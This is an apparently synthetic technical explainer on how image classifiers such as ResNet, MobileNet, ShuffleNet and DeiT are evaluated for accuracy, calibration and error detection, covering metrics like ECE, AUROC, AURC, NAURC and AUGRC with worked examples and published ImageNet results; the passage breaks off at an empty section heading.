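# Accuracy, Calibration and Error Detection Across Image Classifier Architectures

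## Image classifiers, their confidence and what flagging an error means

An image classifier is a program that takes a picture and assigns it one label from a fixed list. Modern classifiers are neural networks, and most users download one that somebody else has trained and use it unchanged. The network also gives each label a number between 0 and 1, which most software presents as the network's confidence. People rely on this number when a mistake would be serious. *Revisiting the Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (Minderer, Djolonga and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of a medical system that passes its low-confidence images to a physician. In such a system, an image with a wrong label and high confidence never reaches the physician. The number is much more reliable for some networks than for others, and a more accurate network does not always give a more reliable one.

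### ImageNet-1k

Most comparisons of classifiers use ImageNet-1k, the dataset of a yearly competition that began in 2010. *ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge* (Russakovsky, Deng and colleagues, 2014) describes its 1,000 categories, 1,281,167 training images, 50,000 validation images (50 per category) and 100,000 test images. The organisers did not release the test labels, so researchers usually use the validation images as the test set, as *Hierarchical Concept-based Interpretable Models* (2026) does.

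Top-1 accuracy is the share of images for which the network's best guess matches the label. *The Artificial Intelligence Cognitive Examination* (2025) defines a looser measure, top-5 accuracy, as the share of images whose true label is among the five most confident outputs. "Accuracy" on its own means top-1. With 50,000 images, one percentage point is 500 images, and the sampling error for a network near 80% accuracy is about 0.2 percentage points.

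The labels are mostly accurate, though some are debatable. The organisers gathered candidate pictures from Flickr and search engines and paid online workers to vote on whether each one showed the category in question. Russakovsky and colleagues checked 1,500 test images by hand and found five wrong labels. The categories include 120 breeds of dog, some of which look alike. Each image also has only one label, even if it shows several things, so a network's answer counts as an error even when it correctly names another object in the picture.

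### The designs

ResNet, MobileNet and ShuffleNet are convolutional networks, while DeiT is a transformer. Convolutional layers slide small filters, often three pixels by three, across the image, and each filter produces a "channel", a map of where its pattern occurs. Later layers apply filters to the channels from earlier layers.

*Deep Residual Learning for Image Recognition* (He, Zhang and colleagues, 2015) introduced ResNet because adding layers to a network could increase its error even on its own training images, which meant overfitting was not the cause. A plain 34-layer network misclassified 28.54% of the ImageNet validation images, compared with 27.94% for an 18-layer one, although the deeper network could in principle copy the shallower one and have its extra layers pass their input through unchanged. ResNet makes this easy with skip connections, which add a block's input x to the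 output of its layers, F(x). The block then outputs F(x) + x, so its layers only have to learn the correction F. Skip connections reduced the 34-layer network's error to 25.03%. The basic connections add no parameters, the trainable numbers in a network. PyTorch's *Models and pre-trained weights*, the catalogue of the torchvision library, lists 11.7 million parameters for ResNet-18, 25.6 million for ResNet-50 and 60.2 million for ResNet-152.

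MobileNet is for phones and other small devices. An ordinary convolution filters each channel in space and mixes the channels together in a single step. In *MobileNets*, Howard, Zhu and colleagues (2017) split this into two steps, which together are called a depthwise separable convolution. A depthwise convolution applies one filter to each channel separately, and a 1×1 convolution then mixes the channels at each point. The number of multiplications and additions, as a fraction of an ordinary convolution's, is 1/N + 1/D², where N is the number of output channels and D is the width of the filter. With 512 channels and 3×3 filters, this is about a ninth, or 52.3 million for one layer instead of 462 million. The whole network has 4.2 million parameters, compared with 29.3 million for the same design with full convolutions, and is about one point less accurate (70.6% against 71.7%). Its successor,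 *MobileNetV2* (2018), uses the same building block, and the torchvision version has 3.5 million parameters.

After that saving, the 1×1 mixing step takes up about 95% of MobileNet's arithmetic. To reduce the arithmetic in this step, Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2017), in *ShuffleNet*, divided the channels into groups and mixed them only within each group. If several such layers follow one another, however, no information crosses between groups. So they shuffled the channels between layers by writing them out as a table with one row per group and reading it column by column, which gives every new group members from all the old ones. With eight groups, shuffling cut the error of their standard-width network from 37.6% to 32.4%. Ma, Zhang and colleagues (2018), in *ShuffleNet V2*, measured actual running speed and found that heavy grouping slows a network down. Their revised version, which is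 the one in torchvision, drops the grouped 1×1 convolutions, sends half of the channels past each block unchanged, and keeps the shuffle. Its four sizes run from 1.4 to 7.4 million parameters.

DeiT is a vision transformer. The original vision transformer, ViT, cuts a picture into square patches and processes them as a language model processes words, using an "attention" operation that lets every patch draw on every other patch in a single layer. ViT's developers trained it on 300 million private images and concluded that transformers generalise poorly from too little data. *Training data-efficient image transformers & distillation through attention* (2020) introduced DeiT, whose larger model, DeiT-B, has the same design as ViT-B but a training procedure that makes ImageNet-1k alone sufficient. Liu, Mao and colleagues (2022), in *A ConvNet for the 2020s*, list DeiT-S at 22 million parameters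 and DeiT-B at 87 million. DeiT also comes in a variant trained by distillation, in which a student network learns to match the outputs of a teacher network. A convolutional teacher worked better than a transformer of similar accuracy. Readers comparing results for "DeiT" need to know which variant produced them.

Two other families come up often. EfficientNet is a line of convolutional networks designed through an automated search. ConvNeXt is a ResNet that Liu and colleagues modified step by step to resemble a transformer, but without attention.

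### What a download contains

An architecture is the plan of a network's layers. To turn it into a working classifier, someone has to train it with a recipe, which consists of a loss to minimise, a set of images, ways of distorting those images for variety, an optimiser and a schedule. The file a user downloads is a checkpoint, a set of weights produced by training one architecture with one recipe.

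PyTorch offers two ResNet-50 checkpoints with the same layers and 25.6 million parameters, but one has an accuracy of 76.13% and the other 80.86%. DeiT-S, at 79.8%, falls between them, so whether "DeiT beats ResNet" depends on which checkpoint was used. The checkpoints are easy to mix up because the old command for a pretrained ResNet-50 loads the weaker weights, while the newer "default" setting loads the stronger ones. That default may also change between PyTorch versions. The correct way to resize and crop images can differ between checkpoints too, and using the wrong one can reduce accuracy.

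Liu and colleagues measured the effect of the training recipe alone by training an unmodified ResNet-50 much as others train transformers, with 300 passes over the data instead of 90, a different optimiser, heavier distortion of the images and label smoothing. Accuracy rose from 76.1% to 78.8%. Label smoothing particularly affects confidence because it moves a small share of the target probability from the true class to all classes equally. At the strength they used, the network trains towards a probability of about 0.9 for the right answer instead of 1. Howard and colleagues trained the original MobileNets without label smoothing, reasoning that small networks overfit less. Comparisons of ResNet with DeiT, or of either with MobileNet, therefore usually reflect differences in training recipe as well as design.

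### From logits to a confidence score

The last layer of an ImageNet classifier produces 1,000 raw scores, one per class, called logits. They can be any size and either sign. The softmax function turns them into probabilities by exponentiating each one and dividing by the total:

pᵢ = exp(zᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ)

Suppose a network outputs logits of 2, 1 and 0 for three classes. Softmax exponentiates them to get 7.39, 2.72 and 1, then divides each by their sum, 11.11, to get probabilities of 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. Logits of 12, 11 and 10 would give the same probabilities, because only the differences between logits matter. The network predicts the first class, and its probability, 0.67, is called the maximum softmax probability, or MSP. MSP is the default confidence score nearly everywhere, and PyTorch's sample code prints it as a percentage beside the label.

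That arithmetic does not ensure that a classifier is right two times in three when its confidence is 0.67. Minderer and colleagues note that minimizing the losses commonly used to train classifiers would produce calibrated probabilities if data were unlimited. Real training sets are finite, however, and networks overfit them.

### Two tests of confidence

Users can want two different things from a confidence score. The first is calibration, which means that confidence should match accuracy, so 80% of the predictions made with confidence 0.8 should be correct. A stricter version requires the same of the probabilities for all 1,000 classes, but most studies look only at the predicted class. The second is error ranking, which means that errors should get lower scores than correct answers, whatever the scores are.

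A confidence score can be well calibrated but useless for detecting errors, or the reverse. *What Can We Learn from the Selective Prediction and Uncertainty Estimation Performance* (Galil, Dabbah and El-Yaniv, 2023) describes two hypothetical models that forecast whether a stock will rise, fall or stay put. Model A is right 95% of the time and assigns 0.95 confidence to every forecast, so it is perfectly calibrated, but its confidence can't distinguish correct forecasts from wrong ones. Model B is right only 40% of the time, but it assigns 0.6 to every correct forecast and 0.4 to every wrong one. Its scores are badly calibrated, yet an investor who acts only on forecasts with 0.6 confidence will never lose.

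The usual measure of calibration is the expected calibration error, ECE. Sort the N predictions into m bins by confidence, compare each bin's average confidence with its accuracy, and average the gaps, weighting each bin by its size:

ECE = Σⱼ (|Bⱼ| / N) × |acc(Bⱼ) − conf(Bⱼ)|

Here |Bⱼ| is the number of predictions in bin j, and a score of zero is perfect. Galil and colleagues use 15 bins of equal width, while Minderer and colleagues use 100 bins with equal numbers of images. The choice of bins can affect the result.

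The usual measure of error ranking is AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. It is the probability that a randomly chosen correct prediction has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting half. A perfect ranking scores 1 and a random one 0.5. In machine learning, AUROC often measures how well a model separates two classes of object, but here it always measures how well confidence separates correct predictions from wrong ones.

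Ten invented predictions are enough to work all of this out by hand. The table puts them in order of confidence.

| Confidence | Outcome | Coverage if the cut comes below this row | Selective risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | right | 10% | 0% |
| 0.96 | right | 20% | 0% |
| 0.94 | right | 30% | 0% |
| 0.90 | wrong | 40% | 25% |
| 0.85 | right | 50% | 20% |
| 0.76 | right | 60% | 17% |
| 0.48 | wrong | 70% | 29% |
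| 0.42 | right | 80% | 25% |
| 0.38 | right | 90% | 22% |
| 0.32 | wrong | 100% | 30% |

Seven of the ten are right, so accuracy is 70%.

A two-bin ECE can be computed by splitting the list at a confidence of 0.5. The upper bin holds six predictions with an average confidence of 0.90 and an accuracy of 5/6, or 0.833, a gap of 0.067. The lower bin holds four, with an average confidence of 0.40 and an accuracy of 0.50, a gap of 0.10. Weighting the gaps by bin size gives an ECE of 0.6 × 0.067 + 0.4 × 0.10 = 0.08. With a single bin, the ECE would be zero because the overconfidence in the upper bin and the underconfidence in the lower bin cancel out, leaving average confidence and accuracy both at 0.70.

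AUROC is the fraction of pairs of one right and one wrong answer in which the right answer has the higher confidence. Seven right answers and three wrong ones make 21 pairs. Three right answers have higher confidence than the error at 0.90, five have higher confidence than the error at 0.48, and all seven have higher confidence than the error at 0.32. The AUROC is therefore 15/21, or 0.71.

### Answering only when confident

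The last two columns of the table show the same predictions as seen by a user who applies a confidence threshold. In selective classification, the system answers only when its confidence exceeds a chosen threshold and rejects the other inputs, perhaps passing them to a person. Coverage is the share of inputs answered, and selective risk is the error rate among those answers. Here, a threshold of 0.5 gives 60% coverage and a selective risk of one in six (about 17%), compared with 30% without a threshold.

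The risk-coverage curve plots selective risk against coverage for every possible threshold. If the three errors were at the bottom of the list, the curve would stay at zero up to 70% coverage and then climb to 30%. With random confidence scores, it would stay around 30% throughout. The actual curve jumps to 25% at the fourth prediction, because one of the four most confident predictions is wrong. On real data, Galil and colleagues show that the error rate of a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, a small ten-class dataset, falls from about 5% at full coverage to about 0.5% when it rejects the least confident fifth of the images.

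### Temperature scaling

Temperature scaling partly corrects poor calibration and takes little computation. It divides all the logits by one number, T, before the softmax. For logits of 2, 1 and 0, T = 2 lowers the top probability from 0.67 to 0.51, while T = 0.5 raises it to 0.87. The user picks the T that makes the correct labels of held-out images most probable. Minderer and colleagues, for instance, set aside a fifth of the ImageNet validation images for this and measured calibration on the rest. The largest logit remains the largest, so the predicted labels and the accuracy stay the same.

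Temperature scaling can change how images rank by confidence. Suppose one image has a single serious rival class, one logit below the top class, and another image has thirty weak rivals, each four logits below. At T = 1, the first has an MSP of 0.73 and the second 0.65. At T = 0.5, these become 0.88 and 0.99, so the second image now ranks higher. Galil and colleagues found that temperature scaling, though designed for calibration, improved AUROC in most of the networks they tried it on.

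### The puzzle

One might still expect a more accurate network to be the better judge of its own answers. The ten predictions show why this can fail. Suppose an improved model gets the last image right, the one at 0.32, and nothing else changes. Accuracy rises to 80%. But that was the easiest error to catch, and the confident mistake at 0.90 is still there: AUROC drops from 0.71 to 0.50, no better than chance, and the two-bin ECE grows from 0.08 to 0.18. Suppose instead the improved model corrects the mistake at 0.90. Accuracy is again 80%, and AUROC goes up to 0.88. (Real networks change their confidences along with their answers, so this is only a sketch.)

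Galil and colleagues evaluated 523 ImageNet classifiers, including EfficientNet-V2-XL and a smaller vision transformer, ViT-B/32-SAM. EfficientNet-V2-XL is more accurate over the whole dataset, but no rejection threshold raises its accuracy on the images it answers above 95%. The transformer exceeds 95% whenever it answers fewer than half of the images, so it is the better choice for a user who needs that accuracy and can accept that many rejections.

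Calibration does not reliably improve with accuracy either, and it can worsen as error ranking improves. Galil and colleagues report that in DLA, a family of convolutional networks, the larger and more accurate models have better AUROC but worse ECE, while the reverse holds in XCiT, a family of transformers.

There are three main possible explanations. The architecture may be responsible, the training recipe may be responsible, or the networks may hold enough information to order their errors well but the MSP may be a poor way to extract it. The first two are hard to tell apart using downloaded checkpoints, because each checkpoint combines a particular architecture with a particular recipe.

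## How reliability is measured, and why the measures disagree

The two stock-forecasting models from Galil and colleagues are simple enough to score by hand. Model A is 95% accurate, and its confidence is always 0.95. Model B is 40% accurate, and its confidence is 0.6 when it is right and 0.4 when it is wrong.

All of Model A's forecasts fall in one bin, where confidence and accuracy are both 0.95, so its ECE is 0. Model B's forecasts fall in two bins. Those at 0.6 confidence are all right and those at 0.4 are all wrong, so confidence and accuracy differ by 0.4 in each bin and the ECE is 0.4. Model B does better on AUROC, however. Its AUROC is 1 because its correct forecasts all have higher confidence than its wrong ones, while Model A's is 0.5 because its forecasts all have the same confidence.

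AURC, the area under the risk-coverage curve, puts Model A ahead again. With tied scores the usual rule, which *ShiftGuard* (2026) states in a study of error detection in image classifiers, is to average over random orderings of the tied predictions. In a random ordering, 5% of Model A's answers are wrong at any coverage, so its AURC is 0.05. Model B's curve stays at zero up to 40% coverage and then climbs to 60%, and the area under it is about 0.23. (Galil and colleagues print 0.12, which does not follow from the definition, but Model B looks worse either way.)

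An investor who has to bet on every stock should buy Model A, because 5% of the bets will be wrong, compared with 60% for Model B. For an investor who can pass, the choice depends on how much a bad bet costs relative to a pass. Out of 100 stocks, Model A leads to 5 bad bets and Model B to 60 passes, so Model B is cheaper if a bad bet costs more than twelve times as much as a pass. ECE, AUROC and AURC don't include this cost ratio, so they aren't enough to choose between the models.

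### Errors caught and errors left

The same conflict arises between less contrived models. Suppose two classifiers each label 1,000 images and pass the 300 labels they are least confident in to a person. Model P makes 200 errors and passes on 120 of them, which leaves 80 errors among the remaining 700 images, a selective risk of 11.4%. Model Q makes 300 errors but passes on 230, which leaves 70, a selective risk of 10.0%, so Q is safer to use in this setup even though it is less accurate overall.

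Suppose instead that P rejects 140 of its errors. That leaves 60, so its selective risk drops to 8.6% and P is the safer model, even though it still rejects a smaller share of its errors than Q does (70% against 77%).

The number of errors left is the total number of errors times the share missed, so a model can reduce it by making fewer errors or by missing a smaller share of them. AUROC measures only how well the score ranks correct answers above mistakes, however many mistakes there are. If "answered" and "rejected" are treated as a two-level score, AUROC is 0.69 for P, 0.83 for Q and 0.75 for the improved P, so Q still scores higher even after P has become safer. Estimating how many mistakes will get through therefore requires selective risk.

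### The area under the risk-coverage curve

Selective risk requires a choice of coverage, and researchers comparing models often have no particular coverage in mind. AURC averages over all of them. Put the N predictions in order from most to least confident, and let R_k be the error rate among the first k. Then

AURC = (1/N) × Σₖ R_k

and lower is better. For the ten invented predictions used earlier, this is the average of the selective-risk column, 0.167.

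A classifier with error rate r and random confidence scores has an AURC of r, because its risk is r at every coverage. A perfect ranking does not bring AURC to zero, since at full coverage the system has to answer the images it gets wrong too. Geifman, Uziel and El-Yaniv (2018), in *Bias-Reduced Uncertainty Estimation for Deep Neural Classifiers*, worked out the lowest possible value. A perfect ranking puts all the correct predictions first, and they make up a share 1 − r of the images. Selective risk is therefore zero until coverage c reaches 1 − r. Beyond that point the answered images include a share c − (1 − r) of errors, so the risk is

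[c − (1 − r)] / c = 1 − (1 − r)/c

Integrating this from c = 1 − r to c = 1 gives

perfect AURC = r + (1 − r) ln(1 − r)

For small r this is close to r²/2. The integral approximates a sum over individual images, and the two differ very little. For a network with an error rate of about 29% on CIFAR-100, a dataset with a hundred classes, Geifman and colleagues got 0.04802 from the sum and 0.04800 from the integral.

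An AURC is hard to interpret without the classifier's error rate. Cattelan and Silva (2023) point out in *How to Fix a Broken Confidence Estimator* that an AURC of 0.05 can be perfect for one classifier and random for another. By the formula, it is perfect at an error rate of 30% and random at 5%.

Geifman and colleagues therefore subtracted the AURC of a perfect ranking, which leaves the excess AURC, or E-AURC. It is 0 for any perfect ranking, whatever the accuracy, but it still depends on accuracy when the ranking is uninformative. Galil and colleagues compare two classifiers with constant confidence, one with 20% accuracy and one with 80%. Their E-AURCs are about 0.32 and 0.18, so the more accurate one looks better even though neither classifier's confidence distinguishes its errors from its correct predictions.

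Cattelan and Silva fixed this by dividing by the excess AURC of a random score:

NAURC = (AURC − perfect AURC) / (r − perfect AURC)

Under NAURC, a perfect ranking scores 0 and a random one scores 1, whatever the classifier's accuracy. The main reason given for preferring it to AUROC is that, for a given classifier, NAURC rises and falls with AURC, so tuning a confidence score to lower one also lowers the other. *When should we trust the annotation?* (2026), a study of identifying molecules from mass spectra, uses the same formula but calls it relative AURC.

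### Confident errors and AUGRC

Traub, Bungert and colleagues (2024) object to how AURC weights errors in *Overcoming Common Flaws in the Evaluation of Selective Classification Systems*, and the objection also applies to its excess and normalised versions. An error at position t in the ordering raises every R_k from k = t onwards by 1/k, so it adds (1/N) × (1/t + 1/(t+1) + … + 1/N) to the area. On 50,000 images, an error in first place adds about 16 times as much as one halfway down.

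A comparison of two confidence scores on CIFAR-10 shows the effect. One comes from a network that learned during training when to withhold a prediction, and the other from running a network repeatedly with random parts switched off. The first has higher accuracy and AUROC but a worse AURC. Its AURC is worse because of a handful of its 446 errors, including four very confident ones that produce the first four peaks in its risk-coverage curve. The most confident errors were on images that were ambiguous or wrongly labelled. ImageNet also has debatable labels, so AURC there may partly reflect labelling mistakes.

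Their replacement divides the number of errors answered by all N images, including the rejected ones, instead of by the number answered. They call this generalised risk, and the area under its curve is AUGRC. It has a simple meaning. Draw two predictions at random and use the confidence of the first as the threshold. AUGRC is the chance that the second is wrong and still gets through. If the first is right and the second wrong, this happens with probability 1 − AUROC, and if both are wrong it happens half the time. Writing a for accuracy,

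AUGRC = (1 − AUROC) × a(1 − a) + ½(1 − a)²

A random score gives an AUGRC of r/2, and a perfect one gives r²/2. Raising either accuracy or AUROC while holding the other fixed always lowers AUGRC, but does not always lower AURC. At 80% accuracy and an AUROC of 0.85, raising accuracy by one point lowers AUGRC about as much as raising AUROC by 1.8 points.

Traub and colleagues ranked 13 confidence scores on six datasets, and replacing AURC with AUGRC changed the top three on five of them. Still, AURC weights high-confidence errors heavily for a reason. A user who accepts answers for only the most confident 5% of images will notice one wrong answer among them much more than one among all the images. AURC reflects this because it averages the risk per accepted answer that users at different coverages would face, whereas AUGRC averages the risk per image submitted.

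### A fixed target

Coverage at an accuracy target is the largest share of images a model can answer while keeping its accuracy on them at or above a set level. Galil and colleagues call it the most natural measure when an application sets the required accuracy. Cattelan and Silva report that, with a 98% accuracy target, the vision transformer ViT-L/16-384 can answer 61.9% of ImageNet images, the smaller ViT-B/32-SAM 36.2% and EfficientNet-V2-XL none.

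This measure's weakness is that the best model can depend on the target chosen. When two models' risk-coverage curves cross, each model is better over part of the range, which a single number can't show.

The table gives each measure for Models A and B and for the ten invented predictions. The last column gives the measures for the same ten predictions after a change considered earlier, in which the model correctly classifies the image it is least confident about and nothing else changes.

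| Measure | Model A | Model B | Ten predictions | Ten, last error corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 95% | 40% | 70% | 80% |
| ECE | 0 | 0.40 | 0.08 | 0.18 |
| AUROC | 0.50 | 1 | 0.71 | 0.50 |
| AURC | 0.050 | 0.233 | 0.167 | 0.157 |
| Excess AURC | 0.049 | 0 | 0.103 | 0.126 |
| NAURC | 1 | 0 | 0.44 | 0.75 |
| AUGRC | 0.025 | 0.180 | 0.120 | 0.110 |
| Coverage at 80% accuracy | 100% | 40% | 60% | 100% |
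| Coverage at 99% accuracy | 0% | 40% | 30% | 30% |

All the measures in the table treat all errors alike. On ImageNet, confusing two breeds of terrier counts as much as confusing a dog with a truck. *UtilityBench* (2026), which evaluates language models, proves that two systems can have identical AURCs even when one makes much more serious mistakes, and that AURC can rank two systems in the opposite order to a measure that accounts for how serious errors are. ImageNet comparisons nearly always use a plain count of errors, although selective risk can be computed with other losses, and *A Novel Characterization of the Population Area Under the Risk Coverage Curve* (2024) recommends allowing for this where classes are unbalanced.

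### The dispute over AUROC

The main argument against AUROC is that it can fall when a classifier improves, as the last two columns of the table show. Correcting the final error lowers selective risk at 100% coverage and leaves it unchanged at every lower coverage, yet AUROC falls from 0.71 to 0.50.

Ding, Liu and colleagues (2019) showed in *Revisiting the Evaluation of Uncertainty Estimation* that AUROC can improve when a classifier becomes less accurate. They trained a DenseNet, a convolutional network, on CIFAR-10, then marked its 300 least confident correct predictions on the 10,000 test images as wrong, without changing any confidence scores. Accuracy fell from 95.3% to 92.3%, but AUROC rose from 0.937 to 0.981. AURC got worse, rising from 0.0044 to 0.0061, as it should when a model only loses correct answers. They concluded that AUROC is fair only for comparing confidence scores for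 the same predictions, and that relying on it rewards researchers for making a classifier less accurate.

They raise the same objection to excess AURC, and their figures support it. Calculated from their accuracies and AURCs with the formulas above, excess AURC improves slightly as the 300 errors are added. NAURC, which was introduced later, has the same problem and improves from about 0.07 to 0.04. AURC and AUGRC both get worse.

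Galil and colleagues defend AUROC on three grounds. First, they argue that the experiment is artificial, because a network that changes its answer to an image will normally change its confidence too. Second, they argue that the altered network has gained something, because with enough added errors its ranking becomes perfect and, like Model B, it then offers answers without risk. Third, across the 523 classifiers they tested, the rank correlation between AUROC and accuracy was 0.03, and the model with the highest AUROC had the fourth-highest accuracy.

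The second argument is weak. When the altered network's ranking becomes perfect, the predictions it still gets right are those the original network already made with more confidence than any of its errors. A user of the original network could have accepted only those predictions and also seen no errors. The correlation of 0.03 is better evidence, because it shows that high AUROC does not usually come from low accuracy among real checkpoints. But it does not rule out the effect Ding and colleagues describe. Accurate networks might have better confidence scores, which would raise AUROC, and fewer easy errors left to catch, which would lower it by about as much.

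Galil and colleagues are more convincing about what AUROC is for. A new method can improve AURC through better accuracy, better ranking or both, and someone trying to improve confidence scores needs to know which. AUROC helps with this diagnosis because it does not depend directly on accuracy, but for the same reason it is not enough on its own for choosing a model. A more accurate network with a lower AUROC may have a worse confidence score, or it may have stopped making the mistakes that were easiest to detect.

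AUROC and AURC can also disagree about which of two equally accurate models is better. Ding and colleagues proved that, at equal accuracy, one model has the better ROC curve everywhere exactly when it has the better risk-coverage curve everywhere. If the curves cross, the two areas can rank the models in opposite orders. Suppose two models each make two errors in ten predictions, ranked from most to least confident. The first model has its errors in first and last place, which gives an AUROC of 0.50 and an AURC of 0.30. The second has them in fourth and sixth place, which gives a worse AUROC of 0.44 but a much better AURC of 0.17. The confident error in first place accounts for nearly all of the first model's AURC. Cattelan and Silva object to tuning a confidence score on AUROC because such disagreements mean the result may not be the best score for selective classification. AUROC and AUGRC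 cannot disagree in this way at equal accuracy, as the formula for AUGRC shows.

### Estimating calibration error

ECE has a different problem because its published value depends on how the researcher divides the predictions into bins. Minderer and colleagues describe two opposing biases.

Wide bins hide calibration errors, as when a single bin gave the ten invented predictions an ECE of zero. Ding and colleagues found the same problem in a real model, their unaltered DenseNet. In the bin for confidence between 0.9 and 1, average confidence and accuracy differed by only about 2 points, yet only half of the predictions between 0.90 and 0.91 were correct. Most predictions in the bin had confidence above 0.98, so their small error outweighed the large one in the bin's average.

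Narrow bins inflate the measured calibration error. When a bin holds few images, its measured accuracy differs from the true value by chance, and these differences do not cancel because ECE adds up absolute gaps. If a perfectly calibrated network is tested on 40,000 images split evenly into 100 bins, chance alone produces an average gap of about 0.016 in a bin where the true accuracy is 80%. With 15 bins, the gap is about 0.006. Minderer and colleagues measured an ECE of 0.0185 for one ResNet-based model after temperature scaling, using 100 bins and the same number of images. A perfectly calibrated network of similar accuracy might score around 0.01 on the same test.

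This second bias also depends on accuracy, so it can distort comparisons between networks. Chance deviations are largest when a bin's accuracy is near 50% and shrink as it approaches 100%. In a bin with 98% accuracy, the gap of 0.016 drops to about 0.006. Less accurate networks have more images in the bins with large deviations, so their ECE is inflated more. Minderer and colleagues plotted ECE against classification error for a family of ResNets and found a nearly straight line whose direction depended on the number of bins. The more accurate networks looked worse calibrated with few bins and better calibrated with many. A claim that calibration improves or worsens with accuracy is therefore hard to interpret unless the bin count is reported.

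*Mitigating Bias in Calibration Error Estimation* (2020) found that the best number of bins depends on the type of bin, the number of samples, the distribution of confidence scores and the true calibration curve, which is what the researcher is trying to measure. The paper proposes starting with two bins and adding more as long as accuracy keeps rising from each bin to the next. Futami and Fujisawa (2024), in *Information-theoretic Generalization Analysis for Expected Calibration Error*, derived limits on the bias, along with the number of bins that minimises it.

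Bins with equal numbers of images are generally better than bins of equal width. Modern classifiers give most images high confidence, so some equal-width bins are nearly empty and others are overfull. *Understanding Model Calibration* (2025), an introduction to the subject, reports that bins with equal numbers of images have lower bias. Galil and colleagues used different bins from Minderer and colleagues, so ECE values from the two studies are not directly comparable.

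Minderer and colleagues' own remedy is to look at accuracy and ECE together. The set of models that no other model beats on both measures rarely changed with the binning, even when the ranking by ECE did. To weigh differences in ECE against differences in accuracy, they also compared two networks from one family, one with 8 points less classification error and the other with an ECE lower by 0.009. They assigned a fixed penalty to each rejected image and a larger one to each mistake. The more accurate network had the lower total penalty at every rejection rate up to 70%.

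### How large a gap must be

The sampling error of about 0.2 points on 50,000 images applies to one network's accuracy. When two networks are tested on the same images, an unusually easy or hard sample tends to raise or lower both accuracies, so the difference between them is more certain than it would be with separate images. If one network is right and the other wrong on 10% of the images, the standard error of the difference is 0.14 points, and a gap of about 0.3 points is unlikely to be chance.

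By a standard approximation, an AUROC of 0.85 at 80% accuracy has a standard error of roughly 0.002, so gaps below about 0.005 are weak evidence of a real difference.

The sampling error in NAURC depends more on the network. Cattelan and Silva repeated their tests on ten random selections of 45,000 of the 50,000 images. With MSP as the confidence score, NAURC had a standard deviation of 0.0006 for VGG16, an older convolutional network, and 0.0032 for EfficientNet-V2-XL. These figures understate the uncertainty because the selections share most of their images. Results on new sets of images would vary about three times as much, which implies standard errors of about 0.002 and 0.01. Cattelan and Silva say that gains below 0.003 are invisible on a risk-coverage curve, and they ignored gains below 0.01 when comparing confidence scores. For two different networks, 0.01 is a reasonable minimum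 for a meaningful difference, or nearer 0.03 if both make many confident errors, as EfficientNet-V2-XL does.

To count as a real difference, an ECE gap between two networks should exceed about 0.005 when both use the same bins, and it should persist when the number of bins changes. Results at low coverage need particular care because they rest on fewer images. A network that answers 10% of 50,000 test images with 99% accuracy makes 50 errors in 5,000, give or take 7, so its true accuracy could easily be 98.8% or 99.2%. If the accuracy-coverage curve is nearly flat there, a shift that small can greatly change the coverage at a 99% accuracy target. Rabanser and Papernot (2025), in *What Does It Take to Build a Performant Selective Classifier?*, note that this noise shrinks with the square root of the number of test images, so halving it takes four times as many.

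These thresholds apply to a single planned comparison. Comparing 84 networks with one another involves 3,486 pairs, and if all the networks were equally good, about 174 pairs would still differ significantly by chance at the usual 5% level. To address this, Traub and colleagues drew 500 random resamples of each test set, ranked the confidence scores on each, and corrected for multiple comparisons. But their significance test treats the resamples as separate observations, so drawing more of them can make a trivial difference look significant, and the size of a gap is a better guide than its p-value.

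A larger test set also cannot show how much of a checkpoint's score is due to chance in training. Training the same architecture twice with the same recipe but different random starting weights produces somewhat different scores. Traub and colleagues averaged over five training runs on most of their datasets. Published ImageNet checkpoints usually come from a single run, so even when the test set is large enough to establish that two checkpoints differ in performance, the gap may be too small to attribute to their architectures.

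## ResNet, MobileNet, ShuffleNet and DeiT side by side

Cattelan and Silva ran 84 released ImageNet classifiers on the validation images and measured how well MSP ranked each classifier's errors below its correct predictions. The table lists their ResNets, MobileNets and ShuffleNets in order of accuracy, with three other networks for comparison: AlexNet, which won the ImageNet competition in 2012; Wide-ResNet-50-2, a ResNet-50 with twice as many channels inside each block; and ViT-B/16, a vision transformer. The parameter counts come from PyTorch, and AURC is calculated from accuracy and NAURC using the formulas given earlier. Lower is better for both NAURC and AURC.

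| Network | Parameters (millions) | Accuracy | NAURC | AURC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | 61.1 | 56.5% | 0.223 | 0.184 |
| ShuffleNetV2 x0.5 | 1.4 | 60.6% | 0.219 | 0.157 |
| MobileNetV3-small | 2.5 | 67.7% | 0.193 | 0.110 |
| ShuffleNetV2 x1.0 | 2.3 | 69.4% | 0.198 | 0.103 |
| ResNet-18 | 11.7 | 69.8% | 0.200 | 0.101 |
| MobileNetV2 | 3.5 | 72.2% | 0.281 | 0.109 |
| ShuffleNetV2 x1.5 | 3.5 | 73.0% | 0.286 | 0.106 |
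| ResNet-34 | 21.8 | 73.3% | 0.191 | 0.083 |
| MobileNetV3-large | 5.5 | 75.3% | 0.219 | 0.080 |
| ShuffleNetV2 x2.0 | 7.4 | 76.2% | 0.282 | 0.089 |
| ResNet-50 | 25.6 | 80.8% | 0.322 | 0.075 |
| ViT-B/16 | 86.6 | 81.1% | 0.234 | 0.059 |
| Wide-ResNet-50-2 | 68.9 | 81.6% | 0.359 | 0.078 |
| ResNet-101 | 44.5 | 81.9% | 0.263 | 0.061 |
| ResNet-152 | 60.2 | 82.3% | 0.256 | 0.058 |

Without the three comparison networks, there are 12 checkpoints and 66 ways to pair them. In 39 pairs the more accurate network has the worse NAURC by more than 0.01, which is roughly the smallest meaningful difference. In 16 pairs it has the better NAURC by more than that, and in the other 11 the difference is 0.01 or less. Among these checkpoints, then, the more accurate network's confidence is usually worse at ranking its errors. But twelve networks from three families are not a fair sample of all classifiers,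 and accuracy and AUROC were almost uncorrelated across the 523 that Galil and colleagues tested.

AUROC ranks the five networks in the same order. Cattelan and Silva report 0.862 for MobileNetV3-small, 0.852 for MobileNetV3-large, 0.849 for AlexNet, 0.817 for MobileNetV2 and 0.792 for Wide-ResNet-50-2. A randomly chosen error from Wide-ResNet-50-2 therefore has higher confidence than a randomly chosen correct answer about 21% of the time. For MobileNetV3-small, which is 14 percentage points less accurate, the figure is about 14%. AlexNet misclassifies more than two fifths of the images, but its confidence separates correct answers from errors better than Wide-ResNet-50-2's does.

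The ResNet-50 row describes the newer of PyTorch's two checkpoints, and the older one could have a quite different NAURC.

### When worse ranking outweighs better accuracy

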